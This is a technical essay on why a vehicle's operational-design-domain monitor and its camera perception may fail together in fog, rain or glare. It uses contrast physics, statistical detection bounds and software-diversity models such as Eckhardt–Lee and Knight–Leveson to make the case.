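# Common-Cause Failure of Domain Monitoring and Perception in Automated Driving

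## Operational domains, runtime checks and common causes

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle without a human driver. Its makers design it to work within a limited set of stated conditions, such as road type, light and visibility, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, repeats the SAE wording and notes that an ODD may restrict weather, place, time of day, traffic and road features.

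Regulators are beginning to build on the idea. On 28 July 2026, the UN Secretary-General received a draft regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems, which will take effect as adopted unless objections stop it within six months (United Nations, 2026). The regulation would require such a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document* deals separately with what happens when a system operates outside its ODD.

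One invented example is used throughout. A carmaker sells a highway driving system whose ODD is a divided highway, in daylight, with visibility above 150 m. A camera behind the windshield feeds a neural network that finds lanes, vehicles and people. The sensors and networks that do this for the driving task are called the task perception. A second piece of software, the domain check, monitors whether the car is still inside its ODD as it drives. If visibility drops to 90 m, the domain check should raise an alarm.

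Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. The domain check supplies only the detection. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that a runtime monitor can identify that a system no longer meets its requirements but cannot determine what to do about it. Detection also has to be early, because at 30 m/s the example car covers 150 m in five seconds. This is a reason to prefer the formulation in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, where the monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

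*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as establishing whether the current conditions, as the vehicle's sensors measure them, satisfy the ODD specification. A measurement error can therefore produce a wrong result even when the comparison logic is correct. For example, if the true visibility is 90 m, below the specified minimum, but the car measures 200 m, above the minimum, the check will allow it to keep driving. The paper also describes the measurement techniques as largely unstandardized.

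### Why the safety proof is conditional

Control engineers can prove a lot about a car when its exact position and its distance to the next vehicle are known. That knowledge is lost when a neural network estimates these values, because nobody has a specification of when its output is accurate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a "perception contract" to provide such a specification.

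Write x for the true state of the car (position, speed, gap to the vehicle ahead) and e for the environment (light, fog, rain). Task perception produces an output h(x, e), the controller g turns this into a command, and the state one step later is f(x, g(h(x, e))). A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of tolerable outputs. It has to satisfy two conditions, for a set R of safe states and a stated set E′ of environments:

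- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in E′, the output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every x in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to a next state that is again in R.

A car that starts in R therefore stays in R as long as the environment stays in E′. For the highway system, E′ contains the environments with visibility above 150 m, and M(x) might allow an error of 5 m in the gap to the car ahead. When visibility is above 150 m, the perceived gap is within 5 m of the true gap, and so the car keeps its distance. At 90 m the car may still be safe, but the proof does not apply.

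Even inside E′, the premise rests on ordinary evidence. Domain experts choose which environmental factors matter, and developers check conformance against data. Miao and colleagues simulated 45 cruise-control scenarios, across several kinds of weather and road, in which the original system violated safety. A correction derived from contracts kept the car safe in 33 of them, and Miao and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures came from contracts that did not fully conform.

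The car cannot monitor the perception error itself while driving, because that would require the true state x, which it needs the network to estimate. It can try to determine whether e is still in E′. The guarantee depends on this condition, and the domain check has to establish that it holds.

Guarantees for conventional sensors can be conditional in the same way. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's maker guarantees an error bound if the car ahead has a certain minimum width. The laser sensor's maker guarantees one if the air is free of particles such as rain and snow. The third reading comes from a camera network with no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera network produces.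 In rain, the laser guarantee no longer applies, and the developers have to test the system in simulation for the conditions the guarantees leave out. A manufacturer can instead exclude those conditions from the ODD, but excluding rain only helps if the car detects it.

This division of labour is about a decade old. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposed verifying a system at design time under explicit assumptions about its environment, then monitoring at run time whether those assumptions still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) add that a guarantee no longer holds once its assumptions fail, and is very hard to re-establish on the road. They also note that many anomaly detectors have no clear connection to any guarantee. For example, it is hard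 to know how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a proof about collisions. A useful domain check therefore has to track the condition that the proof uses.

### Misses, false alarms and coverage

A domain check produces a miss when it fails to report that the vehicle is outside its ODD, and a false alarm when it reports an exit although the vehicle is inside. Ruchkin and colleagues write that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not." This holds within their proof, but on a real highway an unnecessary stop carries some danger. If a system stops in every light haze, its makers will also be under pressure to make the check less sensitive, which produces more misses.

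A safety engineer wants to know the check's coverage, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when task perception is failing. Neither of the previous quantities quite measures this. In an invented example, the highway system drives into fog outside its ODD 100 times and the check raises no alarm on 5 of those occasions, a miss rate of 5%. Task perception fails on 8 of the 100 occasions and never otherwise. If the misses are independent of the perception failures, coverage is about 95%. If all 5 misses fall among the 8 failures, the miss rate is still 5%, but the check catches only 3 of the failures and coverage is 37.5%.

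Leaving the ODD and losing perception are also different events. At 140 m of visibility, outside the ODD, the network may still find every vehicle, so a check that raises no alarm has made a harmless miss. At 160 m the network may overlook a person in grey clothes. The check is right to report that the car is inside its ODD, but coverage still suffers. Some researchers narrow this gap by basing the ODD on the network's abilities. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for instance, derives a readable ODD specification from the conditions in a training dataset under which an object detector worked reliably. This helps only as far as the dataset represents the road. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found that existing methods did not express the ODD directly in quantities, which makes it difficult to say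 how wide the gap is in a given vehicle.

### Common causes, cascades and healthy components

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), usually known as ISO 26262, provides terms for describing why a domain monitor might raise no alert when perception fails. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another element to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail, without one failure causing another.

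Both cascading and common-cause failures can happen in the highway system. For example, the domain check might estimate visibility from the farthest lane marking that the driving network has detected. If the network detects markings that are not there, the check receives bad input and reports a clear road, which is a cascade. Giving the check its own network, with no connection to the first, removes this cascade, but fog can still be a common cause of failure because it degrades the images that both networks receive.

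ISO also defines a common-mode failure, in which the elements fail in the same way. Its example is a system that compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and then enters a safe state. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system doesn't detect the fault. The highway system could fail similarly if task perception misses an obstacle and the domain check misses the fog, because the two results would look consistent.

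Applying this vocabulary to fog stretches it a little. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error, but in fog the camera, processor and software may all be working as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system has no faults but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. It calls this inadequacy a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, such as fog in front of a working camera, a triggering condition.

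A check designed to detect faults can miss an insufficiency. Self-tests that look for dead pixels, low voltage or missing frames can all pass in dense fog, because nothing has broken. An insufficiency may also lie in the specification. If 150 m was the wrong limit for the speeds the car drives, even a flawless domain check will enforce the wrong boundary. The physical boundary of the component also matters. ISO notes that the optical properties of the windshield can be relevant to the safety of a camera, and a check whose sensor is behind the same windshield is subject to them too.

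### What fog, rain and glare do to an image

Fog is the best-understood of the triggering conditions, because meteorologists have studied it for a century. Droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the observer, and they scatter light from the sun and sky into it. The second contribution, airlight, makes a distant dark object look brighter until it matches the horizon behind it. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of guidance from the World Meteorological Organization, gives the resulting law, which Koschmieder established in 1924:

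C(d) = C₀ · exp(−σd)

Here C₀ is the contrast of the object against the horizon at very short range, C(d) is its apparent contrast at distance d, and σ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how much light the air removes per metre. The law assumes even illumination along the line of sight.

Meteorologists measure visibility, V, as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes this as roughly, though not exactly, the visibility a person would judge from the contrast of a distant object. Setting exp(−σV) = 0.05 in the law gives V = ln(20)/σ, or about 3/σ, so the 150 m limit in the example corresponds to an extinction coefficient of about 0.02 per metre. The following figures, calculated from the same law, show how much of an object's original contrast remains.

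| Visibility | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 150 m | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 75 m | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |

Halving the visibility squares the fraction of contrast that remains, so near objects lose little contrast and far ones lose much more. A car 100 m ahead keeps 14% of its contrast at the ODD's visibility limit and about 2% at half that visibility.

The 5% figure is a convention about human observers. Koschmieder's threshold was 2%, and WMO reports proposals from below 1% up to 20%. With a 2% threshold, the same fog would have a visibility of nearly 200 m, so an ODD that specifies "150 m" without the threshold is ambiguous. Neither threshold describes what a particular camera and network can detect. In the dark, the distance at which a lamp is visible depends on its intensity and the surrounding light as well as on the fog. Tail-lights may be visible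 from much farther away than an unlit pedestrian.

The law fits rain less well. WMO considers the relation between light transmission and visibility valid for fog droplets but advises more care with rain or snow. Water on a car's windshield also distorts near and far objects alike, and the distortion changes with every stroke of the wiper. Even in clear air, glare from a low sun can saturate part of the image, so that an object in that direction disappears at 20 m as readily as at 200 m while the rest of the frame stays sharp. A domain check that measures only meteorological visibility would then report nothing, which is correct unless the ODD also sets a limit on glare.

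In all three cases, the disturbance affects the image before any software processes it. In fog, the factor exp(−σd) that hides a stopped car also fades the lane markings, signs and skyline that a camera-based check would need to judge visibility. US regulators have raised this difficulty with Tesla. The domain check may therefore fail because of the condition it is meant to report. The joint risk depends on how often this happens when task perception is also failing, which in turn depends on what the check needs from the image and whether fog removes that too.

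## Whether a shared sensor means a shared failure

A simple argument suggests that a domain check is useless if it reads the same camera as task perception:

1. Fog degrades the camera's data.
2. Task perception fails on degraded data.
3. The domain check reads the same data.
4. Therefore, the domain check fails too.

The circularity argument is that the car would need good images to discover that its images are bad. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) raises a related worry. It leaves out neural networks that detect unusual inputs because such a network "would itself require another ODD." This is an assurance problem, since developers would need separate evidence of where that network works, but it does not show that the network fails in fog.

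The circularity argument is also invalid as it stands. Its premise is about task perception, but its conclusion is about a different task. Connecting them requires the assumption that every computation on degraded data fails. A program that measures lost contrast is a counterexample, because the loss is what it measures.

### Why fog can be easier to detect than a car

Task perception is much harder than the domain check. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated a camera with 1280 × 960 pixels and a 100° field of view. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at a distance of 100 m would cover about 80 of that camera's 1.2 million pixels. Task perception has to find the car in those 80 pixels and work out which lane it is in. The domain check only has to decide whether visibility is above 150 m, and it can use the road, verges, signs and skyline.

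Fog also measurably reduces the contrast in a camera image. Airlight brightens a lane marking and the asphalt next to it by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference in brightness between them. That difference shrinks with distance by the factor exp(−σd). If two equally white markings are 30 m and 60 m ahead, the difference at the farther one is 55% of the difference at the nearer one when visibility is 150 m, and 37% when visibility is 90 m. *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy and piecewise stationary time series* (2018) reviews several methods that estimate visibility from lost contrast, including one that uses the most distant object on the road surface with a contrast above 5%. In fog-chamber tests reported in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a standard camera recorded considerably less contrast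 as the fog thickened.

Perception does not have to fail in fog either. Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear images, and in clear weather it found 62% of the annotated vehicles, all of them within 100 m. In fog, it found 56% at 165 m visibility, 44% at 100 m and 25% at 50 m. Detectors of the same type, each trained on one of these fog densities, found 64%, 67% and 59% respectively. So, at least in simulation, the foggy images still contained much of the information about the vehicles, but the first detector had not learned to use it.

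The most direct test of the circularity argument comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran a neural network that detects the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Alongside it they ran a simple check that flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. They applied synthetic fog and other corruptions to 2,212 test images. The percentages below, calculated from their results, show how often the detector erred and how often the check flagged the image.

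| Test images | Detector wrong | Flagged, all images | Flagged, when detector wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |

The last column rises from 37% to 96% as the fog thickens, whereas it would fall if the circularity argument were right. At each fog level it is also close to the share of all images that the check flagged, so the check flagged images about as often when the detector failed as when it succeeded.

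This is good evidence against the argument, but it only weakly suggests that such a check would be adequate in a car. The check flagged 19% of the uncorrupted images, which would be far too many on a highway. The detector was wrong on 20% of those same images, so fog probably caused only a minority of the errors in the foggy sets. Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's errors but didn't make the check flag images more often.

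### Four ways the check can still fail

Regulators assume that systems can detect bad conditions but may miss some. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The United Nations acknowledges in its regulation on driver assistance, where a human remains in control, that a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. A check might miss such conditions for at least four reasons.

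The camera may record nearly the same data inside and outside the ODD. An object 100 m away keeps 14.5% of its contrast when visibility is 155 m and 12.7% when visibility drops to 145 m. Worn paint or a dirty windshield can hide a difference that small. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, reports that camera-based methods mostly sort visibility into ranges dozens of metres wide. Confusing two conditions is often harmless when both are this close to the limit, but it is more dangerous when very different conditions produce similar images. On an unlit road at night, the distant part of the image is black in both clear air and thin fog.

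Even when the data do differ, perception may fail at a milder level than the one that triggers the check. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a drone detector at ten levels of synthetic fog. Accuracy fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, and most of the loss came at the lighter levels. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest levels and missed it at the third. The fog levels do not correspond to real distances, so the result gives no threshold for a car, but it suggests that a check tuned to obvious fog would respond too late.

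There may be no natural place to put the threshold. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They point out that nothing in the images determines which step takes them outside the domain. One solution is to base the threshold on the error that the rest of the system can tolerate, as perception contracts do. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds a bound on perception errors into the controller and uses the monitor to predict when perception will violate that bound.

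An alarm can also be correct but late. A check that detects fog after the car has driven 100 m into it would score well in a test that records only whether an alarm occurred.

Finally, the check may read the outputs of task perception instead of the image. If fog hides a stopped car, the object list is empty, just as it is when the road is clear. The objects that are still detected may not reveal the problem either. In simulations by Panwar and colleagues, a detector trained in clear weather found fewer vehicles in fog with 165 m visibility, but 82% of its reports were correct, compared with 81% in clear weather.

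Comparing outputs can reveal an error only when the outputs disagree. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes some monitors that look for inconsistencies in the detected objects from one image to the next. This could reveal a car that suddenly disappears, but not one that the detector never found. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, consider a test that compares the obstacles found by a camera with those found by a laser sensor. The test can still pass if both sensors miss the same obstacle.

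Reading the detector's internal signals may not solve this problem. Dario and colleagues also tried a check that examines signals inside the network for each runway the detector reports. In fog, it caught only 21% to 27% of the images that the detector got wrong. They attribute this to the check depending on the network, since whatever disturbs the network can disturb the check too. The circularity argument applies best to this design.

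### A limit for any check on given data

Better software can fix a badly placed threshold or a reliance on object lists, but it cannot distinguish between conditions that produce the same sensor data. A formula quantifies how much this limitation matters.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the data that reaches the check inside the ODD, and P₁ the distribution outside it. Each covers the whole mix of roads, traffic and light the car encounters there. Any check, however complex, raises an alarm for some set A of possible data and raises none for the rest. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A).

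The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Rates of convergence for robust geometric inference* (2015) writes it as a supremum over all events B:

TV = sup |P₀(B) − P₁(B)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The alarm set A is one of the events B, so P₁(A) − P₀(A) cannot be larger than TV. Therefore:

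miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − P₁(A) + P₀(A) ≥ 1 − TV

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, leads to the same limit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states that any test has a positive probability of one of the two errors unless the distributions are essentially disjoint.

Suppose that TV is 0.9 for the highway system and its makers hold false alarms to 0.1%. The two error rates must add up to at least 10%, so the check misses at least 9.9% of exits, whichever algorithm it uses.

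The true figure may be much worse. If 90% of out-of-domain images look like nothing inside the ODD and the other 10% are indistinguishable from ordinary driving, a perfect algorithm misses about 10%. Suppose instead that out-of-domain and in-domain images differ only in one measurement, and that its values form two equally wide bell curves, one for each group. The same TV of 0.9 then puts the centres of the curves 3.3 standard deviations apart, and holding false alarms to 0.1% means missing 42% of out-of-domain images. That limit is not especially strict, because a check that makes a separate decision on each of ten frames per second would still average 36 false alarms per hour.

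Reaching the limit also requires knowing both distributions, and developers cannot collect examples of every condition outside the ODD. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* cites a proof that, in several settings, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect inputs from outside the training distribution.

### What processing and extra frames can add

Processing the data further cannot increase TV, a result called the data-processing inequality. Suppose software converts the camera data z into g(z), and the check raises an alarm when g(z) falls in a set B. A check on the original data could raise the same alarms by flagging every z that g sends into B. The limit for the original data therefore applies to both checks.

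Processing can still help a particular algorithm. When Panwar and colleagues applied a dehazing method to their densest fog, the detector trained on clear images found 44% of vehicles, up from 25%. The method made the remaining information usable by the detector, but as they note, it could not recover what the fog had erased. Better training could likewise bring a domain check closer to the limit, but it would not change the limit itself.

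Processing can also reduce TV. If a car's software stretches every image to a standard contrast before passing it on, it removes some of the evidence of fog. This may suit the driving network, but it is a reason to give the domain check the original camera data.

Another frame is new data and can increase TV. For n independent samples, *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) gives the following limit on the improvement:

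1 − TV(n samples) ≥ (1 − TV(1 sample))ⁿ

With a TV of 0.9 for one frame, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 10%. With two independent frames it could fall to 1%, and with three to 0.1%. Frames from a moving car share the same fog, road and dirty windshield, so they are far from independent and the real gain will usually be smaller. However, as the car approaches a sign, successive frames show it at different distances, which reveals how quickly its contrast changes.

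The car keeps moving while the check collects these frames. Braking from speed v at constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 75 m from 30 m/s at 6 m/s². If the check waits one second to collect ten frames, the car needs 105 m to stop. Suppose an unseen stopped car is 90 m away when the first frame arrives. With an immediate alarm and full braking, the highway system stops 15 m short of it. With the one-second delay, it hits the stopped car at about 13 m/s (48 km/h).

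Rules for real vehicles leave little time for this. The United Nations requires a lane-keeping system to detect at least 110 m ahead at 110 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s². The braking takes up 93 m, and the car covers the remaining 17 m in about half a second. If the driver does not take over, the system brings the car to a stop in a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for which the regulation's target is a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 112.5 m.

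*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses such distances to choose the number of frames. Its system detects airport signs from an aircraft taxiing at 15.4 m/s and must do so within 85 m. The aircraft travels 66 m while the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The system bases each decision on 12 images.

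### When perception is failing too

The limit so far concerns every exit from the ODD, including those in which perception still works. Let Q be the distribution of the data outside the ODD at the moments when task perception is failing. Replacing P₁ with Q in the derivation gives:

miss rate during these failures ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, Q) − false-alarm rate

The coverage of these failures is therefore at most TV(P₀, Q) plus the false-alarm rate. This limit can be much higher or lower than the limit for exits in general. Suppose that TV is 0.9 over all exits and that perception fails in 8% of them. Two extreme cases are then possible. If the failures happen in the densest fog, and no image from inside the ODD resembles it, the limit allows a coverage of 100%. If the data during the failures look exactly like ordinary driving inside the ODD, the check raises an alarm no more often than it does there,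 so its coverage is 0.1%.

Failures inside the ODD reduce coverage further. Guérin and colleagues measured a similar effect in image classifiers by simulating a perfect detector of images from outside the training distribution. In most of their tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors because those errors occurred on images that counted as part of that distribution.

### Five difficult scenes

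The circularity argument describes dense daytime fog, but that is where it is weakest. At a visibility of 50 m, an object 100 m away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast. Task perception may lose most distant vehicles, but the whole upper part of the road scene also turns a uniform grey, which rarely happens inside the ODD. A check that uses the image should raise an alarm within a frame or two, so the main danger is a check that uses only the object list.

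Fog is harder to detect at night. The highway system's ODD excludes darkness, but suppose its makers extend it to night driving. The contrast law assumes even illumination, which headlights do not provide, and most of the landmarks that show lost contrast by day are invisible at night. Fog can still be detected when it scatters the headlights back towards the camera or puts halos around lamps. On an empty, unlit road in thin fog, though, there are no other lamps and the backscatter may be faint. The images will then overlap with those from a clear night, and TV will be lower than by day. Published results may hide this difference. For example, half the scenes in *FogDrive* are at night, but the detection rates above combine day and night.

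Low sun is a different problem, because it may ruin only part of the image. Dario and colleagues tested a related problem by brightening whole images. At the mildest setting, their check flagged 85% of the images that the detector got wrong, and at the strongest it flagged all of them. But if the sun saturates 3% of the pixels, the image's average brightness and amount of edges may hardly change, even though those pixels could cover the stretch of road where a person is standing. The information about the person would be lost, but any program that checks for saturated pixels in the car's path could easily detect the glare, so a miss would be the fault of the check's design.

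A car 80 m from a fog bank is still in clear air, so a check that measures conditions at the car correctly reports that it is inside its ODD. But if the car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², it has to start braking within 5 m, or 0.17 seconds, to stop before the fog. If it starts braking after one second, it enters the fog at 17 m/s.

The check therefore has to recognise the bank from a distance. *DMRVisNet* (2021) proposes a network that maps visibility across the image, so it can represent uneven fog. In a single frame, a pale patch on the road ahead might still be a fog bank, a white truck or bright sky beyond a crest. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) instead forecasts the ODD variables several steps ahead and issues a warning when the probability of leaving the ODD passes a threshold. This suits visibility that declines gradually, but if the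 only input is visibility at the car, the earlier measurements contain no sign of the bank.

Spray in heavy rain comes and goes within seconds as the car follows a truck and the wipers clear the windshield. Visibility in the surrounding air may stay above 150 m, so an ODD that mentions only visibility does not exclude spray. The closest comparison in the experiments above is frosted blur, which can damage detection without making brightness or edges unusual enough to trigger a check. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* suggests that conditions such as rain and snow could require a combination of sensors. Extra frames are also less useful than in steady fog, because a check that averages over five seconds may smooth out a one-second burst of spray, while one that reacts to single frames may raise an alarm every time the car passes a truck.

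## How to calculate the chance that both fail together

Scenes that are difficult for task perception are not always difficult for the domain check. Dense daytime fog, for instance, is hard for perception but easy for the domain check to detect. How often both fail at once depends on how these difficulties overlap, and the average failure rates of the two components don't measure that overlap.

Suppose that perception fails for 9.2% of the time the highway system spends outside its ODD, and that the check misses 9.6% of that time. Multiplying the two gives a joint failure rate of 0.88%. This is correct if the failures are independent, but otherwise it can be far too low or too high.

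### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee proposed a model in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews both versions. The central quantity is the difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a component fails in situation x. In the original model, θ(x) is the proportion of the programs developers might have written that would fail on input x. For an existing car, x can be a kind of situation, such as night fog, and θ(x) the proportion of moments in that situation when the component fails.

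Let θ_P(x) be the probability that task perception fails in situation x, and θ_M(x) the probability that the domain check misses. Let q(x) be the share of out-of-domain time that the car spends in situation x. The overall rates are then averages over the situations:

p_P = Σ q(x) θ_P(x)  and  p_M = Σ q(x) θ_M(x)

The model assumes conditional independence. Once the situation is fixed, a perception failure makes a miss neither more nor less likely. The probability that both fail in situation x is therefore θ_P(x) θ_M(x), and over all out-of-domain time:

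P(both fail) = Σ q(x) θ_P(x) θ_M(x)

The covariance of the two difficulty functions is Σ q(x) (θ_P(x) − p_P)(θ_M(x) − p_M). Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum above minus p_P × p_M, so:

P(both fail) = p_P × p_M + Cov(θ_P, θ_M)

The covariance is positive if the check tends to miss more often in situations where perception fails more often, and negative if it tends to miss less often in those situations. It is zero if either component has the same failure rate in every situation.

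Eckhardt and Lee considered two programs from the same development process, so both have the same difficulty function. The covariance is then the variance of that function, which cannot be negative. Even if the programmers never communicate, their programs will on average fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, unless every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In a five-input example from Littlewood and colleagues, a random program fails on 0.58% of demands. Two random programs fail together on 0.37% of demands, about 110 times the 0.0034% obtained by squaring 0.58%.

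Littlewood and Miller allowed the two development processes to differ, which makes a negative covariance possible. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A domain check offers more reason to hope for one than a second program for the same task does, because detecting fog and detecting cars are different problems. But developers would still have to measure the covariance.

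### Three checks with the same miss rate

Suppose the makers of the highway system extend its ODD to clear nights and add a limit on glare. The table gives invented failure rates for perception and for three possible domain checks.

| | Day fog | Night fog | Glare | Overall | Both fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of out-of-domain time | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% | | |
| Perception fails | 2% | 10% | 50% | 9.2% | | |
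| Check A misses | 1% | 10% | 60% | 9.6% | 3.31% | 64% |
| Check B misses | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.88% | 90% |
| Check C misses | 15% | 2% | 0% | 9.6% | 0.24% | 97% |

For check A, the calculation is:

0.6 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.0331

All three checks miss 9.6% of out-of-domain time, but check A fails together with perception almost 14 times as often as check C. The product p_P × p_M is 0.88% for all three. The covariance adds 2.43 percentage points to this product for check A, adds nothing for check B, and subtracts 0.64 points for check C. The average miss rate therefore doesn't determine the joint risk, even when perception stays the same.

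Glare is present 10% of the time but accounts for 91% of check A's joint failures. If the check's developers eliminated every miss in day fog, the joint failure rate would fall only from 3.31% to 3.30%. Halving the misses in glare would reduce it to 1.81%.

Lowering a check's overall miss rate can even put the car at greater risk. Suppose the developers of check C adjust it so that it misses 5% of day fog, 2% of night fog and 10% of glare. Its overall miss rate drops by more than half, to 4.6%, but the joint failure rate rises from 0.24% to 0.62%. A developer who minimised the overall miss rate would choose this version.

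To express these figures in driving time, suppose the car spends 1% of its time outside the ODD. Both components would then fail together for an average of 1.2 seconds per hour of driving with check A, and for less than 0.1 seconds with check C. These averages do not give the probability of a joint failure during a particular trip, because failures may cluster in a long fog bank. Littlewood and colleagues warn that independence at each step, given the operating condition, does not determine how failures correlate over a whole mission. That correlation also depends on the sequence of conditions.

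### When failures are linked within one kind of weather

Conditional independence depends partly on how finely the developers describe the situations. "Glare" covers both a sun directly above the lane and a sun off to one side. Suppose each accounts for half of all glare. With the sun above the lane, perception fails in 90% of moments and check A misses in all of them. With the sun to the side, the rates are 10% and 20%. The averages for glare are still 50% and 60%, as in the table, but the two components fail together in 46% of glare instead of 30%. The overall joint failure rate rises from 3.31% to 4.91%.

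Littlewood and colleagues add a second covariance to account for this:

P(both fail) = p_P × p_M + covariance between situations + average covariance within situations

Splitting glare into two rows would move the extra 1.6 percentage points from the last term to the one before it. The total would stay the same, but developers who kept the coarse table and assumed independence within each row would omit those 1.6 points.

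The sum of the products probably underestimates the joint failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues expect a narrow class of inputs to pose similar problems to the designers of both components, which would make the covariance within each class positive. If so, an assessor should not accept a joint failure rate lower than the sum. A dirty windshield could have the same effect in the highway system, because it can make both components worse in every row of the table.

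Shared development can also link the failures. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the model to cover influences on both teams, such as a correction to the specification or a common set of test cases. Each influence can add a covariance between the components' failures, even when the input is fixed. They prove that, when the two development processes are statistically identical, replacing one shared, randomly chosen set of tests with an independently chosen set for each team cannot increase the expected joint failure rate, provided everything else stays the same. If the processes differ, the result still holds as long as the shared influence tends to help or harm both components together.

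A shared training dataset could make two networks' failures correlated. If it contains few images of low sun, both networks may learn to handle low sun badly. Separate datasets would help if their gaps were different, but two datasets recorded on the same sunny afternoons could have the same gap. The strength of this correlation between real perception networks has to be measured.

Salako and Strigini note, however, that correcting an error in the common specification may make each component so much more reliable that both fail together less often, even if their remaining failures are more likely to coincide. Withholding information about glare from the team that builds the domain check would therefore be a poor way to make the check independent of perception.

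### An experiment with separately written programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption used software with no physical sensors. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification but separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

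Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

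Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

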